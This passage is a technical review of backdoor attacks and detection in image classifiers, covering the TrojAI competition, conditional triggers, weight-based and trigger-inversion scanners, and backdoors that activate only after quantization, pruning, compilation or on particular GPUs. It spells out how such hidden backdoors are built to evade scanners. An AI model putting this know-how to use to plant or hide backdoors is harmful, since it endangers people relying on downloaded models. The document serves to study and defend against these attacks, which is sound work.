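Both methods assume that a backdoored model outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. Cover images violate this assumption. The DFBScanner tests covered attacks that send every class to one target and attacks that send each class to a different one, and in both the trigger works on every class. The HTell tests also included clean-label attacks and LOTUS, but an average over 21 kinds of attack gives little idea of how well the method detects a trigger tied to one class.

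A class-specific backdoor could still leave traces in the last layer, since the network must somehow assign marked stop signs to the target class. Testing this would require running these scanners on models trained with cover images and reporting the results separately, as the TrojAI competition did for several kinds of conditional trigger.

Once a tester has a suspicious pattern, checking it takes little work. They can paste it onto, say, 50 pictures from each class, which is only 2,150 pictures for 43 classes, and again count the answers for each class separately instead of relying on the overall average.

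## The TrojAI competition: how often detectors find conditional backdoors

Most detection results so far come from researchers who tested their own detector or attack. TrojAI was a more neutral test because one group planted the backdoors and other groups had to find them in models they had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and extended it in 2022. NIST and several research laboratories built the test models, including some with conditional triggers.

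### A blind test

The evaluators had in mind a customer who has a finished model but not its training data, and wants a program to estimate the probability that the model contains a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters. The five detection rounds on image classification used 6,479 of them.

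In each round, the evaluators split the models into three sets. They published the first set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. The second set stayed hidden on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on this set without an internet connection. The evaluators held back the third set to check whether a team had gradually tuned its detector to the second set by submitting many versions.

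The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better. If a detector gives a model probability $p$ of having a backdoor, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the model has one and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Giving a single clean model a probability of 0.99 incurs a penalty of 4.6, so teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

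### Triggers that depend on class, place or colour

Each picture in the early image rounds was a composite, such as a traffic sign placed over a street photograph. The trigger was usually a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. The evaluators labelled pictures that met the attacker's condition as the target class and trained the model on them along with clean pictures.

The backdoors used three kinds of condition besides the presence of the trigger. A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class. A location-conditional trigger works only in one place, such as the bottom left of the sign. A colour-conditional trigger might work only when the polygon is red. One model could contain up to four triggers, and two different triggers could send the same source class to two different targets.

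Some triggers changed the whole picture, like a photo filter that adds a sepia tone. The evaluators called these "Instagram triggers" and expected them to be hard to find for any detector that looks for a small patch.

The training data also included images that carried the trigger but came from classes the trigger was not meant to affect. These images kept their correct labels, so the model had to learn the condition. The cover images in Tang and colleagues' attack serve the same purpose.

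A small patch can make even a model with no backdoor misclassify a picture, if the patch is an adversarial example. The evaluators therefore trained models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, and kept only the accurate models. As a result, a small patch that changed a model's answer was more likely to be a planted trigger.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

For its weight analysis, one team, ICSI, summarised each table of weights by statistics such as its largest and smallest values, average and spread. It also used singular values, which describe how strongly a table of weights stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these summaries to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

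A simpler method used the weights themselves. For each model, the researchers subtracted the weights of a reference model with the same design. They kept the 25 most informative tables, picked the 1,000 most informative weights from them, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot T+b)}}$$

Here $T$ is the list of selected weights, $\hat y$ is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and $v$ and $b$ are values that the method learns from the published models.

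This method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the September 2022 image round without using any information about triggers. The way the evaluators made the models probably helped. In later rounds, they typically took publicly available pretrained models and trained them a little further, which changes the weights only slightly. Subtracting a reference model's weights then leaves mostly those changes, which would contain any backdoor.

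Models that start from random weights are harder to compare because their neurons end up in a different order, so the 500th weight in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. The method scored only 0.71 on CIFAR-10 models from a separate contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. When the researchers sorted each table's weights by size, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant, the score rose to 1.0. But on the ResNet models from September 2022, sorting cut the score from 1.0 to 0.80. This fits the idea that those models had a common starting point, since sorting would discard useful information about which weights had changed.

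For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the ICSI detector also did worse on larger models. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes instead of the few conspicuous ones a small network may need. Reese and colleagues add that larger models give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more reference models.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Other TrojAI teams used trigger inversion, as Neural Cleanse does, but had to make it faster and better at distinguishing planted triggers from accidental ones.

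K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University, saves time by not searching every class to the end. It works on one class for a few steps, then chooses the next class based on how small each trigger has become and how quickly it is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so the method can return to a class that looked unpromising at first. That class may be the true target, which in one TrojAI model still had a larger trigger than many other classes after several rounds of searching. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class fully.

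Another method, TopoTrigger, makes the search prefer triggers in one connected piece, because an unrestricted search often produces scattered specks. It also looks for several different candidates in case the first is wrong. A separate classifier then uses the candidates' shape and colour, and how well they change the model's answer, to predict whether the model has a backdoor. This classifier must also be trained on reference models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number.

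The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in three later rounds. It includes object detectors because they came from the same image-making process.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

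The variety of the models helps explain the reversal in 2023. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, which suits a classifier that learns what normal weights look like. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs, so there was less of a common standard for normal weights. Trigger inversion depends less on one because it tests each model's behavior. It had also done well in the earlier image rounds, on models the evaluators trained from scratch, with best scores between 0.91 and 0.93.

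Inversion methods can take too long to run. In the August 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes per model, but some existing inversion methods would have needed about 50 hours. ODSCAN, the Purdue team's method for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds. It first picked a few likely pairs of source and target classes, then dropped the unpromising parts of each search as it ran.

### The September 2022 image round

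This round provides the best evidence on conditional backdoors in image classifiers, because the evaluators took more care than before to vary the models evenly. The hidden test set had 216 models, half of them clean. Analysts later studied 96 detectors from six teams and found an average ROC-AUC of 0.924. This is equivalent to rating the backdoored model as more suspicious in about 92% of all possible pairs of a clean and a backdoored model.

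The analysts then examined how 66 attributes of a model affected the chance of a correct verdict. These included the number of classes, the network's design and the details of each trigger. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these attributes, to predict whether the detector's verdict would be right or wrong. They used the trees to estimate how much each attribute shifted the result.

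Neither the number of triggers nor any particular trigger configuration shifted detection accuracy by more than 2%, but the type of trigger did matter. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models with no Instagram trigger, so a small local change was harder to find than a filter over the whole picture. The evaluators had expected the reverse from detectors that search for patches. Part of the explanation may be that weight analysis makes no assumption about a trigger's shape.

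Detectors correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. This fits what Reese and colleagues observe elsewhere, that a large network with a simple task has spare capacity to hide a backdoor. The effect of the network's design varied by team. One team's detectors correctly judged 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of MobileNet models.

The decision trees imitated the detectors closely, with an average score of 97% on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives. But the analysts calculated this score on data that included the models used to fit the trees, so it probably overstates how well the trees capture a detector's behaviour. The analysts also had very few models to work with. In the February 2021 image round, they had around 300, while the attributes allowed about 900 million combinations. A small measured effect is therefore not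 strong evidence that there is no effect.

### Whether conditions defeat detection

Taken at face value, the September 2022 results contradict the claim that making a backdoor conditional hides it from detectors. Tang and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing against class-specific triggers on traffic signs. Three years later, several teams identified most backdoored sign classifiers in a blind test, and the details of the trigger hardly affected detection.

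The two findings can be reconciled because several TrojAI methods don't assume, as Neural Cleanse does, that one trigger sends images from every class to the target. Some search for a change that sends images from one source class to one target class, and others learn how a backdoor affects the weights. A condition can therefore defeat one method while leaving the backdoor detectable by others.

A mathematical result in the final report, from a team at Indiana University Bloomington, helps explain what a condition does for the attacker. The researchers measured the distance $d$ between the honest task and the backdoored one, each treated as a probability distribution over pictures and labels. The smaller the distance, the harder the backdoor should be to detect. They showed that

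$$d\le\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

Here $B$ is the set of pictures on which the trigger would work, and $\Pr(B)$ is their share of ordinary data. The factor $\beta$ measures how heavily the attacker over-represents these pictures once they carry the trigger, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Limiting the trigger to one class does not lower the limit on $d$ if the share of attack images in the training set stays the same. Suppose that share is 2% and the trigger works on only one of 43 equally common classes instead of all of them. $\Pr(B)$ falls to 1/43 of its previous value, but the attacker now takes all the attack images from one class, so $\beta$ is 43 times as large and the limit stays at 0.02. To lower the limit, the attacker has to use fewer attack images, which may weaken the backdoor. The distance itself could still be smaller for a class-specific trigger, because the formula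 gives only an upper limit.

The 0.924 average also warrants caution. The analysts included a detector only if its ROC-AUC was at least 0.85, its cross-entropy was below 0.5 and it had processed more than half of the models, so the average could not fall below 0.85. A method by the research institute SRI, which used histograms of the weights, scored 0.68 in the same round and would not have qualified. The 96 detectors are not independent either, because 69 of them came from three teams that submitted many versions.

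Conditions may mainly affect weaker detectors, so an analysis restricted to good detectors could easily miss their effect. In the February 2023 object-detection round, only one team passed the threshold, and its detectors were not sensitive to most details of the trigger. When the analysts relaxed the threshold to include two more teams, those teams' detectors were sensitive to the trigger's size, shape and colour, and to the share of "spurious" triggers, which appear to be the ones that do nothing.

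For September 2022, the evaluators also published 288 models from the same process as the hidden ones and told the teams which had backdoors. A real customer wouldn't get such examples from an attacker. The pictures were also synthetic, with signs pasted onto backgrounds, so the results may not carry over fully to models trained on photographs.

The analysis compared one trigger setting with another but didn't give a detection rate for each kind of condition. It shows that good detectors can find backdoors that use TrojAI's conditions, but not how well they would find backdoors that use other conditions, such as LOTUS's hidden division of a class, or the presence of a red car, which a developer of detectors might never think to include.

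### False alarms and natural trojans

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A detector may flag a clean model as backdoored because the model often mistakes one sign for another. Teams had to add filters to remove such cases.

A harder problem is that some clean, accurate models still respond to certain patterns as if they had a backdoor. For example, a model may learn that cows appear on grass, and an attacker could exploit this by adding grass to a picture of something else. People often call such weaknesses "natural trojans", but Reese and colleagues generally prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

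Evaluators at Johns Hopkins University took each team's best detector and selected as candidates the clean test models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. They found seven among the 50 clean models in the first image round, 11 among 144 in the third, six among 144 in the fourth, and only one among 108 in September 2022.

The researchers then tested whether the candidates had anything in common. For each attribute, they compared the candidates with thousands of random, equally sized groups of clean models. In the fourth image round, the only attribute that stood out was how strongly the evaluators had trained the model to resist adversarial examples. The candidates tended to have had the strongest training, even though the evaluators had used that training to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart.

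With only six candidates, the result could be chance, since about one in 20 unrelated attributes will appear significant when tested at the 95% level. The same association appeared in a later round on text models, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, but the pattern did not hold in every round. The researchers also did not establish that the candidates contained exploitable weaknesses.

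Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a detector finds a pattern that makes a model classify pictures of class V as class T. Ex-Ray finds the smallest group of neurons for which swapping their values between ordinary pictures of V and T makes the model swap the pictures' labels. These neurons represent the normal differences between the two classes. Ex-Ray then does the same for pictures of V with and without the suspicious pattern. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the pattern works by imitating class T, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The method raised the accuracy of two detectors, Neural Cleanse by 25% and ABS by 17% to 41%.

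This distinction is more useful for finding the culprit than for deciding whether a model is safe, because a pattern that works in practice is dangerous whether or not someone planted it. ODSCAN reported that accidental patches could fool clean object detectors more than 50% of the time, while the triggers it recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Attack success rate alone could not separate clean detectors from backdoored ones, so ODSCAN also had to use the detector's confidence in individual objects.

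### Detectors that learned the test

A detector can do well in a competition by learning how the people who made the models tend to make them. The evaluators checked for this by running detectors from each of the second, third and fourth image rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only on the round they were built for. SRI's best fourth-round detectors, for instance, did poorly on the second and third rounds. A team that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third.

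Three of that team's early versions for the fourth round had excellent results on the published models and poor results on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the published models but much better on the hidden ones, and passed the programme's target. In the cases the evaluators examined, results on the test set and the reserve set were similar, so the teams don't seem to have exploited repeated submissions.

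The programme gave teams less help in later rounds, sometimes publishing only one clean and one backdoored model. Most teams adapted. One successful approach was to train several "student" models to copy the suspect model, then look for statistical differences between the copies and the original. These differences tend to be larger if the original has a backdoor. Even so, Reese and colleagues list overfitting among the main unsolved problems.

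Combining detectors from different teams helps somewhat, because they make different mistakes. For the third image round, the evaluators fed the scores of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its cross-entropy on the reserve models was 0.148. Forests restricted to a single team's detectors did worse by at least 0.08 on average. A forest with only five of the detectors scored 0.149, so the variety of detectors mattered more than their number.

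### Weak backdoors and quiet ones

An attacker might try to avoid detection by making a backdoor that works only some of the time. The TrojAI results don't show clearly whether this helps. In the February 2021 image classification round and the August 2022 object detection round, models whose backdoors worked less reliably were harder to detect. In the next round of each kind, September 2022 and February 2023, they were easier to detect. The evaluators did not control reliability directly, so other differences between the models may explain the results.

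*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which compares ten attacks on four datasets, shows why weak backdoors can also mislead researchers. When the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training data, one attack, Adap-Patch, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% on the other two datasets. If a detector finds nothing in the last three models, that doesn't show that the attack is stealthy, because there is hardly any backdoor to find.

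The researchers also summarised how much evidence each type of attack leaves in the picture, the network's internal features and its weights.

| Type of attack | Evidence in the picture | Evidence in the features | Evidence in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch or blended pattern | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Trigger that people can hardly see | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Attack designed to hide among normal features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
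| Clean-label poisoning | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

No type scores low in all three columns, which supports TrojAI's broad lesson that a backdoor usually leaves evidence somewhere. The table also suggests that TrojAI was a fairly easy test, because most of its image triggers were patches, which score high for both features and weights. Clean-label poisoning leaves little evidence in the weights, so a detector that did well in the competition might do worse against it.

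Two measurements of the same thing can disagree. DFBA, an attack that edits a model directly, hides its backdoor in a single channel per layer. The backdoor stands out on measures that look for the most extreme channel, but much less on a measure that combines the evidence differently and examines another layer. None of the ten attacks was specific to a source class, so the study doesn't show how such a condition would change the results in the table.

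### The detectors of 2026

The fast scanners of 2026 have better headline figures than the detectors in TrojAI. One of them, DFBScanner, by Yu and colleagues, builds on an idea that a TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego had already used. The team added up the weights leading to each class in the network's last layer and looked for a class with an unusually large total. A simple backdoor tends to raise the total for its target class, because the trigger has to make that class score highest whatever else is in the picture.

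The reasoning behind it also shows what a condition might change. Suppose the last layer gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h+b_i$, where $h$ is the list of features of a picture, and the trigger shifts those features by $\delta$. For the target class $t$ to beat every other class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the model needs

$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ge\Delta$$

The first term is usually negative because it favours the true class. Training can compensate by raising the weights $w_t$ or the constant $b_t$, and Yu and colleagues found that models differ in which one rises. In one ResNet18 model, the target class's weights looked ordinary on average but its constant was the largest of any class, so a test of the weight totals alone could have missed the backdoor. DFBScanner therefore combines several indicators.

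With a class-specific trigger, the model must predict the target class for triggered images from the source class, but not for triggered images from other classes. Raising $b_t$ a great deal would make the model predict the target for those other classes too. The attacker therefore has to make a smaller change in the last layer, or make earlier layers produce the shift $\delta$ only for the source class. Either could leave less evidence in the part of the model that DFBScanner checks. This is an inference from the formula, not a test result.

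HTell, by Yu and colleagues, measures how the last layers respond to random numbers instead of examining individual weights. It first runs a few images of random noise through the whole network to find the normal range of features for that architecture, then draws the random numbers to suit that range. If the backdoor has enlarged the region of features that the model assigns to the target class, an unusually large share of the random inputs should fall in that region or produce high scores for that class.

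In DFBScanner's benchmark, no other method that needs no pictures detected more than about 64% of the backdoored models. But the researchers tested both new detectors on benchmarks they had built themselves, and Yu and colleagues chose DFBScanner's indicators by checking which ones worked in different settings. The TrojAI experience suggests that both detectors' high detection rates may fall on models made by someone else.

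Even a detector with a high detection rate can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. In a repository of 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, DFBScanner would find about 97. At its false-positive rate of 0.95%, it would also flag about 950 clean models, so only about one alarm in 11 would be correct. For HTell, which has a false-positive rate of 2.11%, about one alarm in 22 would be correct. TrojAI's scores don't reflect this problem because half of its models had backdoors.

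One of the TrojAI teams suggested using weight analysis as a first filter, then running trigger inversion on the models it flags. Weight analysis is fast but only identifies suspicious models, so the second step is useful because inversion can produce a pattern that a person can paste onto pictures and test. If inversion took five minutes per model, checking the roughly 1,050 models that DFBScanner flagged would take about 87 hours on one machine, compared with almost a year for all 100,000.

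## Backdoors that appear only after a model is compressed

Many owners compress a model after testing it, so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. An attacker who controls training can choose the original weights so that compression activates a backdoor. The backdoor then takes effect only when the model has been compressed and the picture contains the trigger.

### How compression changes a network

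Quantization stores a network's numbers with less precision. A full-size network typically uses 32 bits for each weight, while an 8-bit version can distinguish only 256 values. In a simple scheme, the software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

The step is the range of the weights divided by 256. If they run from −1.28 to 1.28, it is 0.01. Two nearly equal weights can then end up a full step apart:

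| | First weight | Second weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0149 | 0.0151 | 0.0002 |
| Divided by the step | 1.49 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
| After quantization | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Rounding has made the difference between the weights 50 times as large. Suppose a trigger raises two features to 100, and the network multiplies each feature by one of these weights and adds the difference between the products to the target class's score. The trigger adds $100\times0.0002=0.02$ at full precision and $100\times0.01=1$ after quantization. If the target class was 0.5 behind the true class, only the quantized network predicts the target class.

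Rounding errors normally do much less harm because they partly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its own weight. If the rounding errors in the weights are independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, the total is typically off by about $\sqrt{1000}\times0.01/\sqrt{12}\approx0.09$. If an attacker picks the weights so that every error has the same sign, the total can be off by nearly 5. This is why 8-bit quantization usually barely reduces accuracy, yet an attacker can still exploit it.

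The software usually quantizes the values that pass between layers as well. Their range depends on the pictures, so the owner often runs a sample of pictures, called a calibration set, through the network to choose the step sizes.

Pruning, the other common method, removes weights that seem unimportant, often because they are small. Some tools remove whole filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one feature. A filter with small weights can still matter if a later layer multiplies its output by a large number. An attacker could train one filter to respond to the trigger and a second, with smaller weights, to cancel that response. Pruning the second filter would then let the trigger take effect.

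With either method, the model the tester inspected and the model the owner runs are different functions. They can give the same label to every picture in a test set and still give different labels to pictures with the trigger.

### A backdoor that is inactive in the full-size model

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, imagined a dishonest trainer, a repository that scans uploaded models for backdoors, and a developer who downloads a model, compresses it and checks only its accuracy. The trainer fully controls the training but not the compression, and knows only that the developer will use a common tool, such as PyTorch's 8-bit quantizer.

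Let $f$ be the full-size model, $\hat f$ the compressed one, $x$ a picture of class $y$, and $x_{tr}$ the same picture with the trigger. For the target class $t$, the trainer wants

$$f(x)=y,\qquad \hat f(x)=y,\qquad f(x_{tr})=y,\qquad \hat f(x_{tr})=t$$

At each training step, the trainer compresses the current network, measures how far the full-size and compressed versions are from these four goals, and adjusts the full-size weights to bring both versions closer to the goals. Rounding makes it hard to calculate which way to adjust a weight, because a tiny change in the weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding in this calculation.

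The researchers used a white square as the trigger and trained five models, each with a different target class, for every combination of network and dataset. They also trained the full-size models to match a clean model's scores, so that detectors would be less likely to flag them as unusual. The pruning results come from a separate set of models, which the developer prunes at an overall rate of 30%.

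| Dataset and network | Full-size accuracy, clean | Full-size accuracy, with trigger | 8-bit accuracy, clean | 8-bit attack success rate | Pruned attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 80.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 91.9% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
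| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 99.2% |

Even a tester who knew the trigger square and pasted it onto test pictures would see almost no effect in the full-size model. After quantization, the same square usually makes the model predict the target class, while accuracy on clean pictures falls by at most half a percentage point.

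The lower averages probably come from a few complete failures. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 80.0% average has a standard deviation of 37.2 points over five models, which would fit four models near 99% and one near 6%. A real attacker could compress each model to test it before publishing and discard the failures, so these averages understate the threat.

Tian and colleagues scanned the full-size models with Neural Cleanse and with MNTD, a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. They set both to wrongly flag 10% of clean models. MNTD detected about 72% of ordinary backdoors, but only about 43% of those that activate after quantization and 32% of those that activate after pruning. Neural Cleanse detected 17% of the quantization backdoors and 28% of the pruning backdoors.

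Scanning the compressed models worked much better, though Tian and colleagues tried this only on CIFAR-10. MNTD's ROC-AUC on quantized models was between 0.89 and 1.00. On pruned models, both detectors scored at least 0.78 in most cases. The clear exception was VGG networks trained to withstand a range of pruning rates, where MNTD scored 0.68 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.18, far worse than guessing. They write that testing the compressed model reliably detects the backdoor, which is too strong given that exception.

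### When the owner compresses the model differently

The attack depends on which way particular weights round, so a different step size can undo it. With a step of 0.004 instead of 0.01, the two weights in the example become 3.725 and 3.775 steps. Both round to 4 steps, or 0.016, and the difference that activated the backdoor disappears.

Tian and colleagues made their attack less sensitive to the developer's choices by relying only on the weights and ignoring the values between layers. They calibrated the models with photographs of house numbers, which look very different from the training pictures. The attack success rate fell to 68.7% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% for VGG-16 on GTSRB, but stayed above 94% for three of the six combinations of model and dataset. For pruning, they trained some models against rates from 30% to 50%. These attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time throughout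 that range, except for one result of 65%.

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) studied only quantization and trained each model against several levels of precision at once. The table gives their backdoor's success rate. On CIFAR-10, a rate near 10% may reflect only the one in ten test images that already belong to the target class.

| Dataset and network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
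|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

Quantizing to 8 bits did not activate the backdoor in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at all, perhaps because the finer steps change the weights too little. In two of the six cases, the backdoor was already active on more than a fifth of the marked pictures in the full-precision model. The main result held up when *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on Tiny ImageNet and again measured a success rate above 90% at 8 bits.

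Hong and colleagues also tested backdoors on models compressed with a different method from the one the attacker trained against. Software can use one step size for a whole layer or a separate one for each filter. A backdoor built for separate step sizes also worked with a single one, but not the other way round. This favours the attacker, because separate step sizes are the default in popular software.

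Methods designed to reduce quantization errors gave mixed protection. Two, OCS and ACIQ, left the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 at about 99% at 8 bits. A third, OMSE, cut it to about 25%, but the rate rose to 88% when the researchers turned off the part of OMSE that limits extreme values between layers. Adding random noise to the weights before quantization had almost no effect, even when the noise was as large as the rounding errors.

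A more targeted change can exploit the attack's dependence on rounding. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, quantize the model once, measure how far each weight moved, shift the original weight a little in the opposite direction, and quantize again:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,(Q(W)-W)$$

If the step size stays the same, this changes the outcome only for weights close to a rounding boundary. With $\alpha=0.05$, the weights 0.0149 and 0.0151 become about 0.01515 and 0.01485, so they round to 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.01 and 0.02. A weight of 0.012 still rounds to 0.01. Yang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero with little loss of clean accuracy. But their procedure picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure. The method also doesn't protect against ordinary backdoors or quantization software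 supplied by the attacker.

### Whether detectors work on a quantized model

Testing the compressed model helps only if the detectors work on compressed models. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) examined this with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, which is active both before and after quantization. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, and tried five defences on each model at three levels of precision.

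Only Neural Cleanse detected any backdoors. It found them in both full-precision models and the 4-bit GTSRB model, but not in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model or either 8-bit model. The backdoors survived quantization, with attack success rates above 99% at 8 bits and above 90% at 4 bits.

Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization defeated all five defences, but four of them had already failed at full precision, probably because of how they were tested. According to the protocol, each defence received only clean pictures. Activation clustering, STRIP and Spectral Signatures (which looks for pictures with unusual internal features) are meant to find poisoned or marked pictures, so they had nothing to detect. Fine-Pruning served here as a check for neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures. The evidence about quantization therefore comes from one detector on two models.

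On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a mask of size 215.6 for the target class, against a median of 282.1, which gave an anomaly index of 2.9. On the 8-bit model, every class had a mask of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that quantization distorts the search so that all classes converge on the same poor solution. A simpler explanation is that the search received no usable gradient, the signal that tells it how to change the pattern. Only the size penalty would then act on the masks, shrinking them all equally. Tian and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on their quantized models because of this gradient problem. They suggest that the detector might work if it ignored the rounding when calculating gradients, as attackers do during training, but they did not test this.

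Pandey and Ye simulated the 4-bit setting by rounding the weights to 16 levels but doing the calculations at full precision, so a gradient was still available. Real 4-bit software may also round the values passed between layers and may not provide a gradient, so Neural Cleanse's success on GTSRB may not carry over. The 4-bit failure on CIFAR-10 isn't very informative, because clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7% and hardly anyone would deploy such a model. They also tested only one attack, so the results don't show how quantization affects the detection of class-specific triggers, warped images or correctly labelled poison.

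### Compilers and processors

A model's outputs can change even without compression. Before deployment, developers often use a compiler, which translates the network into fast instructions for a particular processor. The compiler may combine several steps into one, for example by replacing $(0.1x+0.3)-0.1$ with $0.1x+0.2$. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but computers round after each operation, so the results can differ in the last digits.

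Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that three widely used compilers changed the models' outputs by less than about a millionth and changed none of the predicted classes on a sample of 100 test pictures. Then, without altering the compilers, they built models in which a difference this small activates a backdoor.

The attacker chooses a trigger that drives some early values in the network unusually high, then sets a threshold between those values before and after compilation. Suppose the trigger produces 0.7000001 in the original model and 0.7000005 in the compiled one. The attacker subtracts 0.7000003, and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the original model passes on 0 and the compiled model passes on 0.0000002. The attacker then trains the remaining layers to turn this small signal into a prediction of the target class.

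In tests on six models, each with three compilers on two processors, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and 96.6% to 100% of the time afterwards. On images without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models' predictions matched at least 99.9% of the time. Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SCAn, scored the uncompiled models about as normal as models without a backdoor.

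The attacker can make the backdoor work with only one combination of compiler and processor. In one CIFAR-10 model, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor (GPU). It worked about 11% of the time, which is chance level, with the same compiler on an ordinary processor or with either of the other compilers. A developer who tested the compiled model only on an ordinary processor would have missed the backdoor.

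Chen and colleagues also compiled 100 popular public models and found patterns in 31 of them that could make the original and compiled versions disagree. They started with pictures on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, so a tiny numerical difference could change the answer. This confirms that compilation can change predictions in models nobody has attacked, but it doesn't let an attacker freely choose the target class.

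The processor alone can trigger a backdoor. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, made models that classify one chosen image differently on different GPUs, with no trigger in the image. They moved the model's boundary between two classes close to that image, then reordered or slightly altered the weights until two GPUs classified it differently. They report success rates above 94% for all pairs of GPUs except one pair that gave identical results on ResNet. The backdoored models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. Processing several images together or using lower precision sometimes disabled the backdoor, but not reliably. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, showed that a backdoor can also depend on how many images a model processes at once.

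### Testing the version that will run

Tian and colleagues recommend testing a model in the form in which it will be deployed. The later work extends this advice to the compiler, the processor and the settings, including the calibration set and the number of pictures per batch. Pandey and Ye recommend both running detectors before quantization, when they work best, and validating the exact configuration to be deployed. An owner needs both checks, because scanning only the full-size model would miss the attack by Tian and colleagues, and scanning only the quantized model might miss a simple BadNets backdoor.

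A company that uses three levels of precision, three compilers and four kinds of processor has 36 versions of each model to scan. At ten minutes each, the scans would take six hours of computing, and the company would have to repeat the affected ones whenever it updated a compiler or changed a setting. It can avoid most of this work by settling on one configuration. A public repository can't do the same for its users because it doesn't know how they will compress their downloads. It could offer ready-compressed files and scan those, but users would still run them on different processors.

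Some scans also become harder because compiled programs usually leave out the functions for calculating gradients, so a tester can't run Neural Cleanse on them directly. Methods that use only the model's outputs, such as STRIP, still work in principle, but STRIP needs a picture that contains the trigger.

Comparing both versions' answers on the same pictures takes much less effort, but it will rarely expose an attack, because the attacker has trained the two versions to agree on clean pictures and the tester doesn't have the trigger. A tester could search for pictures on which the versions disagree, much as Chen and colleagues did. Finding one wouldn't prove tampering, however, since the 31 unattacked models also had such disagreements.

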